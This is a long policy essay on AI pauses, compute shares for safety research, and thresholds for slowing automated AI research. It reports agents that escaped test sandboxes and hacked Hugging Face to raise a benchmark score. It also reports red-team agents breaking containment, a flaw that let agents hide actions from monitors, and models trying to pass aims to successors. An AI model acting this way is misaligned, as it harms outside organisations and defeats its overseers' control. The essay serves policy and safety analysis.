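### Escaped agents and training pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. The models involved were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests.

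OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research system and cut off researchers' access. The company had never intended to release the system, so no customer lost a product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the breach had forced the company to pause training. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for the latest models it was preparing to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. The defensive work that followed included a broad investigation of what its models had been doing. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

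OpenAI's safety policy also defines a "critical" level of risk, and Nolan writes that the company has pledged to pause development at that level until it can build better controls. Several outside experts thought the Hugging Face attack might have crossed that level, but OpenAI did not confirm this at the time. In August, according to Reuters, OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. It began releasing Astra in September, two days after putting the model at the critical level. OpenAI can reasonably say that it paused, improved its controls and then continued, as the policy allows, but the company itself decided when the controls were good enough.

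On 20 September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned of this on 23 October.

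OpenAI used those 11 days for defensive work, and AI did much of it. Teams of agents tried to break out of their restricted environments, and some succeeded. They moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents supposed to be isolated from them. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had used and tightened its network restrictions. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes this testing as "high-compute" and says the company used its strongest models for it.

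Some of the benefit went to other organisations. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run code on other people's systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, before anyone knew the bug was a security risk. Brotli's developers had not yet released a new version, so users remained exposed. The developers released updated versions after OpenAI reported the flaw.

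The September pause is the clearest example of either company stopping capability research and turning its AI to defence, but it was small. Even if OpenAI had used all its R&D compute for defence for all 11 days, that would have been only 3 percent of a year's total. Better containment also makes a misaligned model less dangerous but no better aligned, and the immediate purpose of the containment work was to let capability research resume.

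Outsiders also could not be sure that the repairs were complete. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

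Anthropic's agents had also broken into outside systems during tests. In its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The rest of its training could continue.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. If they stay, this could matter more than a short pause, because they would do about 150 engineer-years of work in a year. The same number of people working on defence for 11 days would do less than five. But only part of the work is defensive in the sense used here. Security can keep agents contained and stop thieves from copying a model, while reliability mostly keeps the service running for customers. Because the engineers came from product teams, the move would not by itself have slowed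 capability research.

The US government caused other delays in 2026. Nolan writes that Anthropic suspended access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Such delays restrict sales without stopping research. They may even let a company train its next model on chips that would have served customers.

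### Calls to slow down together

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. According to Altman, OpenAI helped shape the wording.

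The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they wanted to be able to pause later, not to pause now. Some signatories went further in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that companies must coordinate to slow the race.

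On 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Gan cites as arguing that the time gained by slower development should go to safety research. The essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

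Evaluators can show whether a company has moved compute to safety, but they don't move it themselves. The steps that would slow AI down depend on agreement with rivals and other countries. Globes reported that Amodei wanted to slow model improvement without sacrificing commercial advantage or American leadership in AI, and that his plan still lacked details about how it would work. When Anthropic published its 6 percent figure five days after the essay, it said it would expect its measurements to change if companies coordinated on pacing, a forecast that doesn't commit the company to anything.

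### Does competition explain the record?

"Pacing the Frontier" says that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone. Axios calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma, but in the strict version of that problem, each company would keep racing even if it knew that all the others had stopped. The signatories imply that their companies would slow down if others did, which is closer to Carlsmith's example of two countries that each mainly need reassurance about the other. If the companies mean it, a reliable way to verify a slowdown might be enough to get them to slow down. But a company gives up little by supporting a joint slowdown that nobody can yet arrange.

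Competition explains Anthropic's changed promise well, because the new policy makes a pause depend on the company's lead over competitors. It also fits Anthropic's decision to remove from METR's assessment evidence that might help other developers. The registration statement calls Anthropic "first and foremost a research lab" and says that demand for compute has usually exceeded its supply. Gan infers that the company sells less than customers would buy to keep compute for research, partly to stay ahead of rivals.

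It explains OpenAI's first pledge less well. OpenAI made the pledge when its model GPT-4 was widely regarded as the strongest available, so it was better placed than most companies to devote chips to safety without losing the lead. Leike complained about the priority OpenAI gave to products. Products help a company compete, but they also bring in money, so a company with no close rival would still want to sell them.

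The pauses of 2026 also show that a company can stop alone for a short time, since both companies stopped some of their training without waiting for rivals. They had strong reasons of their own, because their agents had attacked other organisations and Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. A company has much less reason to act alone against a distant danger that threatens everyone.

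A rough calculation shows how far a larger safety share might set a company back in the race. Suppose it raises safety from 6 to 12 percent of its R&D compute and takes all of the increase from capability research, which falls from 94 to 88 percent. In Gan's model, the pace of capability research varies with the square root of its compute, so research would slow by about 3 percent. Over a year the company would lose about 12 days of progress, roughly the length of OpenAI's September pause. If the pace instead fell in proportion to compute, it would lose about 23 days. Raising safety to a third of R&D compute would slow capability research by about 16 percent on the square-root assumption, and the company would lose nearly two months a year. With rivals a month behind, it might well refuse to do that alone. Competition is therefore a good reason not to give safety a third of R&D compute, but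 a weaker reason to stay at 6 percent.

Anthropic's explanation for a low figure is that some safety research needs people more than chips. This is partly right, since conceptual work on alignment uses little compute and would gain little from much more. But Leike's team said it did not have enough chips, and safety's share of compute is twice as large in Anthropic's AI-led R&D as in its R&D overall. As AI does more of the research, safety teams should be able to use more compute, and a shortage of people will be a less convincing reason for giving them a small share.

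Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Later figures could help to separate these explanations. If competition keeps the safety share low, that share should rise soon after rivals accept a slowdown that outsiders can verify. If it stays near 6 percent after that, the cause is more likely to be Anthropic's own priorities or a lack of safety projects that could use more chips.

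## Deciding when to shift: the Institute for Progress's conditional scheme

If nobody has agreed what should trigger a shift of AI labour to defensive work, a company can keep putting it off. In August 2026, Fist and colleagues proposed agreeing on the trigger in advance, in a report for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They were responding to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which did not describe when anyone should slow AI down.

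### What a threshold would set off

Under the scheme, experts would first name the automated research activities likely to cause severe risk and set a threshold for each. If AI passed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move researchers and compute out of that activity. Companies could use them to serve more customers or build new applications with existing AI, or to do research that makes AI safer and society more resilient. AI could still improve much faster than it does now. The aim is to avoid jumps like the one in Claude Mythos's hacking ability coming every week or day.

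Fist and colleagues do not think present automation justifies a shift. They want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for evaluating AI, to write guidelines before anyone needs them. The guidelines would cover the thresholds, the human oversight that automated research requires, and the division of resources between capability research and alignment, monitoring and control. They would also include a plan for moving people and chips while keeping the companies in business. Nobody would have to commit to the guidelines. Their main value would be in getting governments and companies to think the problem through in advance.

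The report gives a few possible thresholds as illustrations. One concerns speed, such as models improving by more than a set amount from one version to the next. Others concern particular dangers: AI that finds an efficient way to break a major encryption system, AI that helps someone build an effective biological weapon below a certain cost, or misbehaving AI that causes more than a certain amount of harm. Thresholds based on dangers are easier to defend in public, but they are crossed late. Once AI can break the encryption that banks use, the banks are already at risk, and replacing the encryption could take years. A speed threshold may give earlier warning, but crossing it is weaker evidence that danger is near.

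The scheme also lets companies comply without doing more defensive work. A company that has to give up some capability research will usually prefer to sell the freed compute to customers, because customers pay for it. Guidelines meant to shift effort to defence would need to set how much of that compute must go to defensive work.

### Five criteria and the work to start now

The report sets five criteria for near-term policy. A measure should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should have few drawbacks, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous. It should not systematically disadvantage the more careful companies and countries, or create a regulatory system that somebody is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

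Most of the 23 recommendations are therefore preparations that would be useful anyway. Congress would give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and the institute has previously recommended a staff of 184. CAISI would place some of these staff inside AI companies, advise senior officials directly and sign contracts to support safety research, for example by subsidising compute for alignment teams. The money would buy expertise but very little compute, since $84 million would last about 15 hours at the rate OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. Fist and colleagues call this budget a minimum and expect managing an actual shift to take far more.

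Some defences would start before any threshold is reached. Operation Patchlight, a three-year national programme, would extend the approach of Project Glasswing by giving defenders AI tools and free compute to repair open-source software. Another project would use AI to rewrite insecure code in a safer programming language before 2030. For biodefence, the report recommends $80 million a year for a network to detect new pathogens, stockpiles of respirators, and screening of DNA orders. Much of this work would take longer than Cotra's 12-month window, so it has to begin before a threshold is reached. These defences would also raise the level of AI capability at which a slowdown becomes necessary, since a model that can break into hospitals' computer systems today is less dangerous once the hospitals have repaired their software.

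The criterion about careful countries is the hardest to meet. Fist and colleagues estimate that Chinese models are about eight months behind American ones, so an American shift that lasted a year could lose the US its lead. They would tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and make it harder for Chinese companies to train models on the output of American ones. They think the lead could grow to more than two years in the best case, which would let American companies spare more compute for safety. The same measures might make China less willing to join a slowdown. Fist and colleagues hope to make an agreement possible by developing ways to verify how a rival uses its chips, but by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on such verification.

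### Reading the indicators

A threshold is useful only if somebody can tell when AI has passed it. The table gives the latest values of four indicators that might show this.

| Indicator | Latest value | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI R&D that Claude leads | 26 percent in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's "automated research intern" | Reached in September 2026 | OpenAI |
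| Effect of AI on Anthropic's rate of progress | No sustained doubling | Anthropic |
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 167 in September 2026, up from 150 in August 2025 | Epoch AI |

Anthropic's share has risen the fastest. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the company calculated it by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorting them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did the work, and a separate copy of Claude graded AI's part from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", and at level 5 it works without any human. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, but no task reached level 5.

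An AI grader may be too generous to AI, a risk Anthropic acknowledges, according to Business Today. The list of tasks may also be incomplete. Epoch AI, which created the scale, rated more than 60 AI research tasks and called the result a first attempt that might have missed some. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that a big research project contains a lot of "dark matter", work that fits no category. If so, Claude could lead almost every listed task while unlisted work still held research back.

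Even an accurate figure for the share of research that AI does would not measure how fast research is moving. Suppose AI does its part of the research ten times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their old pace. Automating the first quarter of the work makes research about 1.3 times as fast, while automating the last quarter raises its speed from about 3 times the original to 10 times. Anthropic has already begun to see this pattern. After Claude took over most of the coding, human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

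Many people would therefore think a threshold of 50 percent premature when AI passed it, because research would not yet be moving much faster. But waiting for a higher figure is risky if the share rises quickly. The share will reach 50 percent in February 2027 if it keeps rising by 25 points every six months, but it would have done so by October 2026, about two months after the last measurement, if it follows the S-shaped curve typical of a spreading technology. Two data points are too few to show which is right, and Anthropic did not publish its August figure until 17 September.

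OpenAI's indicator is a milestone instead of a percentage. Its September 2026 post *Research acceleration* defined a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish, with people directing it and setting the priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Whether that counts as an intern depends on how much help an intern may have, which OpenAI also decides. Its next milestone, an automated researcher by March 2028, has the same weakness.

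Anthropic found that AI has not produced a sustained doubling of its progress, and this measure is closer to what a threshold needs to capture. But to measure progress due to AI, the company has to estimate how fast it would have moved without AI. If its progress doubles in a year when it also triples its compute, it can attribute the doubling to the extra compute. Requiring the doubling to be sustained also adds a delay, because nobody can know in the first month whether it will last.

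METR (2026), an outside reviewer, concluded in May that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its finding that this kind of risk was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomy. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all agreed, as many as one in six of their colleagues might disagree. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

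The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models, and its advantage is that an outside organisation, Epoch AI, calculates it. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Fist and colleagues found no recent acceleration in Epoch AI's data as of August, although Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had moved onto a faster trend. Growth in the index sped up by about 90 percent in 2024, well before Claude led even 1 percent of Anthropic's research, so faster progress need not come from automated research. The cause may not matter much for a threshold based on danger, because society has less time to prepare either way.

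An outside index can rate only models that outsiders are able to test, which excludes the unreleased OpenAI system that took part in the Hugging Face attack. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that models now take only months to master tests that were supposed to challenge them for years. Once a model has nearly full marks on every test, its scores have little room to rise, even if progress speeds up.

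The choice of period also matters. METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, and Fist and colleagues report that this length has doubled about every seven months on average since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. A threshold of one doubling every four months could therefore count as passed if growth is measured from 2024, but not if it is measured from 2019.

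Anthropic publishes figures on its monitoring for misaligned behaviour. Mint reports that in August Anthropic's systems checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system marked roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to people. A fall in blocked actions could mean that the agents behave better or have learned to do things the monitor misses.

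### Who should see the figures

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra asked for more revealing information than companies usually publish. Every three months they would report their best internal test scores, whether or not they had released a product. They would also report what fraction of their code changes AI had both mostly written and mostly reviewed. This would show how much authority people had handed over, which matters because having humans approve everything limits how fast research can go. Cotra also wanted companies to report their worst cases of misaligned behaviour, such as a model lying about something important and covering up the logs.

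She considers faster discovery inside a company the clearest signal, though a very late one, and thinks companies should certainly sound the alarm at that point. She thinks test scores alone would not persuade anyone, because scores on each generation of tests reach a ceiling and people then write harder tests.

Cotra would rather see these figures published than sent only to a government. An agency with 10 or even 50 people might not interpret them quickly or confidently enough to raise an alarm, and others might not listen if it did. Researchers are still working out which indicators matter, so they need to debate the data publicly. She imagines a well-known sceptic, such as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, examining the figures and announcing that he had changed his mind. That could persuade people whom a confidential report would not reach. Leaks can't replace publication, because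 rumours at San Francisco parties carry little weight in Washington, London or Brussels.

Companies have reasons to resist sharing such figures, because signs of rapid discovery attract imitators and signs of slow discovery worry investors. Wiblin pointed out that some government agencies can already demand commercially sensitive documents and keep them secret. Companies could also send their figures to an outside body that published only an industry total, but there are so few companies that people might guess each one's figures. Cotra still thinks that reporting to governments is much better than reporting to nobody.

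Fist and colleagues also generally prefer publication, but they would make it voluntary for most figures on automated research. Companies would have to disclose only how they manage risk, what incidents occur and how they intend their models to behave. This leaves a gap in the scheme, because the thresholds may depend on figures that a company could stop publishing when they became inconvenient.

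Existing laws do not close the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require leading developers to publish their plans for managing severe risks, including risks from models used only internally. Neither law makes them report figures on automated research. Fist and colleagues say that neither would have made OpenAI disclose the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 does protect employees who report catastrophic dangers, which might help if a company hid a breakthrough.

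Several stronger bills were before Congress in August 2026. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the Department of Commerce regular confidential assessments of the risks from internal use. Cotra considers such government-only disclosure second best. The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to an early warning, because it would cover an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially speed up AI research. Such proposals can easily stall. In 2024 the US government used emergency powers to collect information from AI developers and proposed a permanent reporting rule, but never finalised it.

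### Missed, gamed or argued away

METR's latest review shows how a threshold could be missed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used private data to examine that section of the August report. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the date it assessed. Better access would not have removed all doubt, because METR noted in its companion assessment that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

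Companies can also game an indicator once it has consequences. Chief executives now boast about a high share of AI-written code. But if a share above 50 percent obliged a company to give up capability research, the company could ask engineers to write detailed instructions that Claude did not need. This would move tasks from level 4 down to level 3, and the research would go almost as fast as before. Outside evaluators could catch some of this by watching how the work is done, but they would have to know the work as well as the engineers do.

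Even a threshold that AI has plainly passed may not lead to action. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* records that experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely automated research was to become dangerous, and that some saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. People who hold that view could accept that Claude leads half of Anthropic's research and still see no reason to respond. Politicians may also refuse to act. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, according to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. A company can also rewrite a commitment before it has to act on it, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped its promise to pause.

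Fist and colleagues answer part of this objection. Some people oppose pacing because they do not expect AI to speed up research very much. If they are sure that AI will never pass a given threshold, they lose nothing by agreeing now to act if it does, while people who fear that it will pass gain a great deal. The agreement is easiest to reach while the outcome is uncertain. To last, it would also have to specify which data to use and who decides whether the threshold has been passed, because people whose forecasts proved wrong would have strong reason to dispute the result.

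### Acting too early and acting too late

Shifting too early would waste some effort, though work such as patching software would still be useful. The resulting loss of credibility may be more serious, because people who have given up billions of dollars for a false alarm will be slower to respond to the next one. Shifting too late may have no value.

Even someone who thinks acting late is far worse than a false alarm has good reason to avoid false alarms, because they can weaken the response to later warnings. Suppose being late is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Acting is then worthwhile once the chance that the danger is real exceeds about 5 percent. Now suppose that a false alarm also halves the chance that companies respond next time, and that there is a 50 percent chance of a real danger later. The false alarm becomes six times as bad as before, and the threshold for acting rises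 to about 23 percent.

Waiting for certainty is risky because the steps between a warning and a shift take time. If a company takes a month to publish its figures, outside reviewers take as long as METR did, the government takes three months to decide and the companies take a month to move their chips, only about three months of a 12-month window remain. Fist and colleagues also fear that governments without a plan would respond crudely to a crisis, for example by banning new data centres, which would deprive defenders of the compute they need.

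Using several indicators can reduce both errors if the response comes in stages. Suppose three independent indicators each have a 30 percent chance of missing a real danger and a 10 percent chance of a false alarm. If any one of them is enough to trigger a response, the chance of missing the danger falls to about 3 percent, but the chance of a false alarm rises to 27 percent. If two have to agree, the chance of a miss is 22 percent and the chance of a false alarm is about 3 percent. Companies could therefore respond to a single warning with an immediate but modest step, such as doubling safety's share of R&D compute, and wait for a second warning before making a large shift. These figures assume that the indicators fail independently, but two of the four in the table come from Anthropic's measurements of itself, so one mistaken assumption inside the company could distort both.

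## Forcing the shift by law: the AI Futures Project's compute shares

The guidelines that Fist and colleagues propose would be voluntary, and a company afraid of falling behind competitors might ignore them. OpenAI's safety framework already allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out. In August 2026, a week after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the AI 2027 scenario, proposed using the law instead. Its *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four rules that the US government could impose. The group worked them out in about a week and calls them tentative.

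| Option | What the law would require | What auditors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary stop | No work on more capable models, for example because all compute has to serve outside customers | Where the compute goes |
| Compute shares | For example, at least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Where the compute goes, and whether the company publishes the safety work |
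| Older models | Only models that finished training at least about nine months ago may do AI research | Which models do AI research |
| Risk ceiling | Each company stays below a set level of risk, for example 1% a month | How dangerous the company's work is |

The group would introduce these roughly in order, starting with the easiest, but would use only one of the second and third. The government would also test the companies' internal models, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index and some private tests, and adjust the rules based on the results.

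A temporary stop is easy to check if every chip in use has to serve outside customers, because a company then has none left for training. Some progress would continue, since the company could generate training data before the stop began and its engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. The simplest version also leaves no chips for safety research. The AI Futures Project would like to allow some safety research, but auditors would then have to distinguish it from capability research.

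### Seventy percent for customers

Under the second option's example figures, a company like Anthropic would increase its customers' share of compute from at most 27 percent to 70 percent, and safety's share from about 4 percent to 25 percent. Capability research's share would fall from perhaps two thirds to at most 5 percent. Gan asks whether customers or capability research should give up the chips that safety needs. Under this option, nearly all of them would come from capability research.

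A company could try to do research through its customers, either by having another firm use its model to produce training data and then buying the data back, or by training on records of customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would forbid both. Auditors with nearly as much access as employees would check that the outside use was genuine, though the group thinks harsh penalties and whistleblower protections might be enough on their own.

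### Publication instead of judgement

Suppose a company tests a way of training a model to check its own reasoning. The method might make the model both more honest and better at mathematics. A regulator would struggle to classify the experiment, since the company knows far more about it than any outsider. Under the group's rule, auditors would check that the company had published the code and results, instead of having to classify the experiment. A company could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

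Publication weakens the motive for hiding capability research in the safety share. Suppose a company uses $10 million of its safety compute to find a better training method. The method would be worth $30 million if kept secret, mostly because it would put the company ahead of its rivals. Once published, it would be worth perhaps $4 million in lower costs, and every rival would save as much. The company would do better to look for such methods with compute whose results it can keep secret.

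But some of the motive remains. The law requires the company to use the safety compute for something, so it may still prefer a $4 million saving to a discovery about deception that saves it nothing. The AI Futures Project allows for this in its projections by assuming that the 25 percent of compute used for safety advances capability as much as another 5 percent used for capability would.

The rule also makes safety research less useful. A company that must publish its experiments will not want to run them on its newest code and methods, because rivals would learn how its best models work. It might test an older or simplified system and miss a fault that appears only in the real one. The group would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture, and researchers could ask the auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would see the full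 records and make sure any capability gains became public. But the exceptions bring back some of the judgement that the rule was supposed to avoid, because someone has to recognise a capability gain.

Because nobody knows how well this would work, the group would start with a minimum of about 5 percent of compute, which would do little harm even if companies spent it all on capability research. Five percent is also close to the share Anthropic already gives to safety, so the first stage would mainly test the publication rules. The government would adjust the rules until the work produced safety progress without much capability progress, and then raise the minimum to perhaps 25 percent. The group considers one alternative competitive with this plan, in which auditors would judge directly whether work was safety research and estimate how much the company's own models would gain from it.

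### How much time the shares would buy

In the group's projections, the shares take effect at a milestone it calls Automated Coder, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. If 5 percent of compute officially goes to capability research and the equivalent of another 5 percent leaks from the safety share, capability research effectively gets 10 percent.

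Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare that ten times less compute might make research about three times slower. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company without pacing, capability research takes about 66 percent of compute. By Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, cutting that to 10 percent would make research about 2.5 times slower. The AI Futures Project's example of a full-speed transition, from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all thinking work, would then take about 44 months instead of 18, or less if the company kept adding chips.

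The group itself objects that fixed shares add most of this time too early. Suppose the 18 months consist of 12 with fairly weak AI, four with stronger AI and two with the strongest. If everything takes 2.5 times as long, the stages last 30, 10 and 5 months. Of the 27 extra months, 18 come in the first stage and three in the last. Yet extra time is most valuable in the last stage, when mistakes are most dangerous and AI can contribute most to alignment and to governing itself.

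Lifland warns that if only the large training runs were slowed, researchers would keep finding better methods. Progress might then jump once the runs resumed, and China could steal the unused methods. This is a reason to limit all the compute for capability research, including experiments.

The group is confident that strict limits should begin around the Automated Coder milestone, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Members disagree about whether strict limits would already help, but all want a moderate trial now, and the group recommends a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent for it. Waiting for the milestone is risky because AI may have passed more dangerous ones by the time people agree that it has reached Automated Coder.

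### Older models for AI research

The third option puts more of the delay late in the process. If AI improves slowly, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, so the rule slows a company only a little. If AI's abilities would otherwise double every month, the old model is nine doublings behind, a factor of about 500. People who doubt that AI can rapidly improve itself might accept the rule, because they would expect it to have little effect.

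The rule would also delay the chance for a model capable of sabotaging AI research to do so, or to train its successor to share its aims. The public would normally be using each model before the company could use it for research, which would give society more time to react.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal worried that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on alignment. The reader also thought it would be hard to define when a model's training ends. A company might keep adjusting a model for months after its main training run and argue that training ended with the main run.

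Auditors would have to check the work of every model that might be doing AI research. Lifland adds that they would need a complete account of the company's chips, because the company could otherwise run a newer model on chips they did not know about. The company could also do the forbidden research through a newer model sold to the public, whether its own or a rival's. The third option therefore requires much the same accounting of compute as the second.

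### A ceiling on risk

These three rules slow AI down whether or not a company's work is dangerous. The AI Futures Project would ideally limit the danger directly. Several independent assessors would work inside each company and estimate the chance that its operations would lead to an irreversible AI takeover in the coming period. The government would average the estimates for each company and require that average to stay below a ceiling.

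The incentives would be more precise than under fixed shares. If a company caught a model trying to pass its own aims to its successor, slowing down would reduce the risk somewhat, but withdrawing the model would reduce it more, and the company would get credit for doing so. A company could also lower its assessed risk by using a less efficient kind of AI whose reasoning people can read. A company with convincing evidence of safety could advance faster and then use the stronger AI for safety research.

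In the group's example, a full-speed transition carries a 75 percent chance of takeover. The ceiling cuts this to around 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. The group says this means an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three leading companies.

The arithmetic is right for a short transition. Over 17 months, three companies have 51 company-months of risk. If the risks are independent and each is 1 percent, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.99 to the power of 51, or about 60 percent, so the chance of takeover is about 40 percent. But the full-speed transition is supposed to take slightly longer, 18 months, and if pacing added a year to that, the same ceiling would allow a total risk of about 60 percent. To hold the total at 40 percent over 30 months, the ceiling would have to be just under 0.6 percent. A monthly limit therefore needs a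 limit on the total as well, or a company could cancel the benefit of a lower monthly risk by taking longer.

The group calls even its own ceiling, a risk of one percent a month, enormously high. American aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. One percent a month is about 14,000 times that rate, for a far worse accident. Still, the full-speed example implies a risk of about 2.5 percent a month for each company, so meeting the ceiling would require a large reduction in risk.

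Nobody can yet measure such a risk to within a percentage point, and METR's assessments of AI companies do not give numerical estimates. Companies would press the assessors for lower figures, and a ceiling on near-term risk might not encourage alignment research whose benefits come years later. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz nevertheless finds this option the most interesting of the four, though harder to carry out. He also likes a minimum share for safety but sees obvious problems in defining what counts as safety.

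### Plan A

The August proposal concerns American companies, but the AI Futures Project would prefer an international agreement. In its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China slow AI development together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Plan A would have companies publish all their AI research, not only their safety research. Kokotajlo wants them to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, according to Axios' *First look*. If the United States did this alone, it would give China its methods without getting China's in return. Under an agreement, both countries would publish. Companies elsewhere could then catch up, which the AI Futures Project wants because it fears that one country or company will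 monopolise powerful AI.

Data centres serving customers would remain private, but slow connections between their chips would make them very inefficient for training. Research would take place at separate sites, where inspectors from several countries would log and publish the work. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips were at sites it could audit. By Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, a secret project with the other 1.5 percent would move at roughly a seventh of the speed that all of China's chips would allow, though it could also use everything the rest of the world had published.

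A long agreement creates another danger, because the world keeps building chips. If the agreement collapsed when there was 100 times as much compute, the race that followed might be ten times as fast. Plan A therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which both countries would have switches that could destroy the new data centres. A cruder alternative is for the United States to build its centres in Mongolia and for China to build its own in Canada, where each could easily seize the other's.

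Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo does not expect it to happen either, but after the Hugging Face attack he raised his estimate of its chances from 15 to 18 percent. He told Lawfare that he may regret how little happens in the scenario before the agreement with China. He now thinks the agreement would be more likely if the United States already had good rules of its own, and the August proposal includes some.

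### If China does not slow down

One reader of the August post thought that American rules would let China take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that American models are four to eight months ahead, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Much Chinese progress comes from training on the output of American models and using methods that Americans discovered, so slowing American AI development would also slow China's. *America First*, a newsletter post from the same month, also notes that the case for a worldwide agreement assumes China might otherwise overtake the United States.

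The group also doubts that racing would preserve the lead. American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments, so China might steal a superhuman system soon after an American company built one. A company that advanced more slowly but improved its security might end up further ahead. China might also adopt similar rules for its own safety. If it instead came close to taking the lead, the United States could speed up again.

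This last reply is the weakest, because the United States would have to know how far China had got and might have to speed up just when AI was becoming most dangerous. The fixed shares make this worse by using up most of the delay early. If rivals allow only about 12 extra months, divided as in the earlier example, eight go to the first stage and just over one to the last. A government worried about China therefore has a particular reason to save its delay for later.

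### Legal power and its abuse

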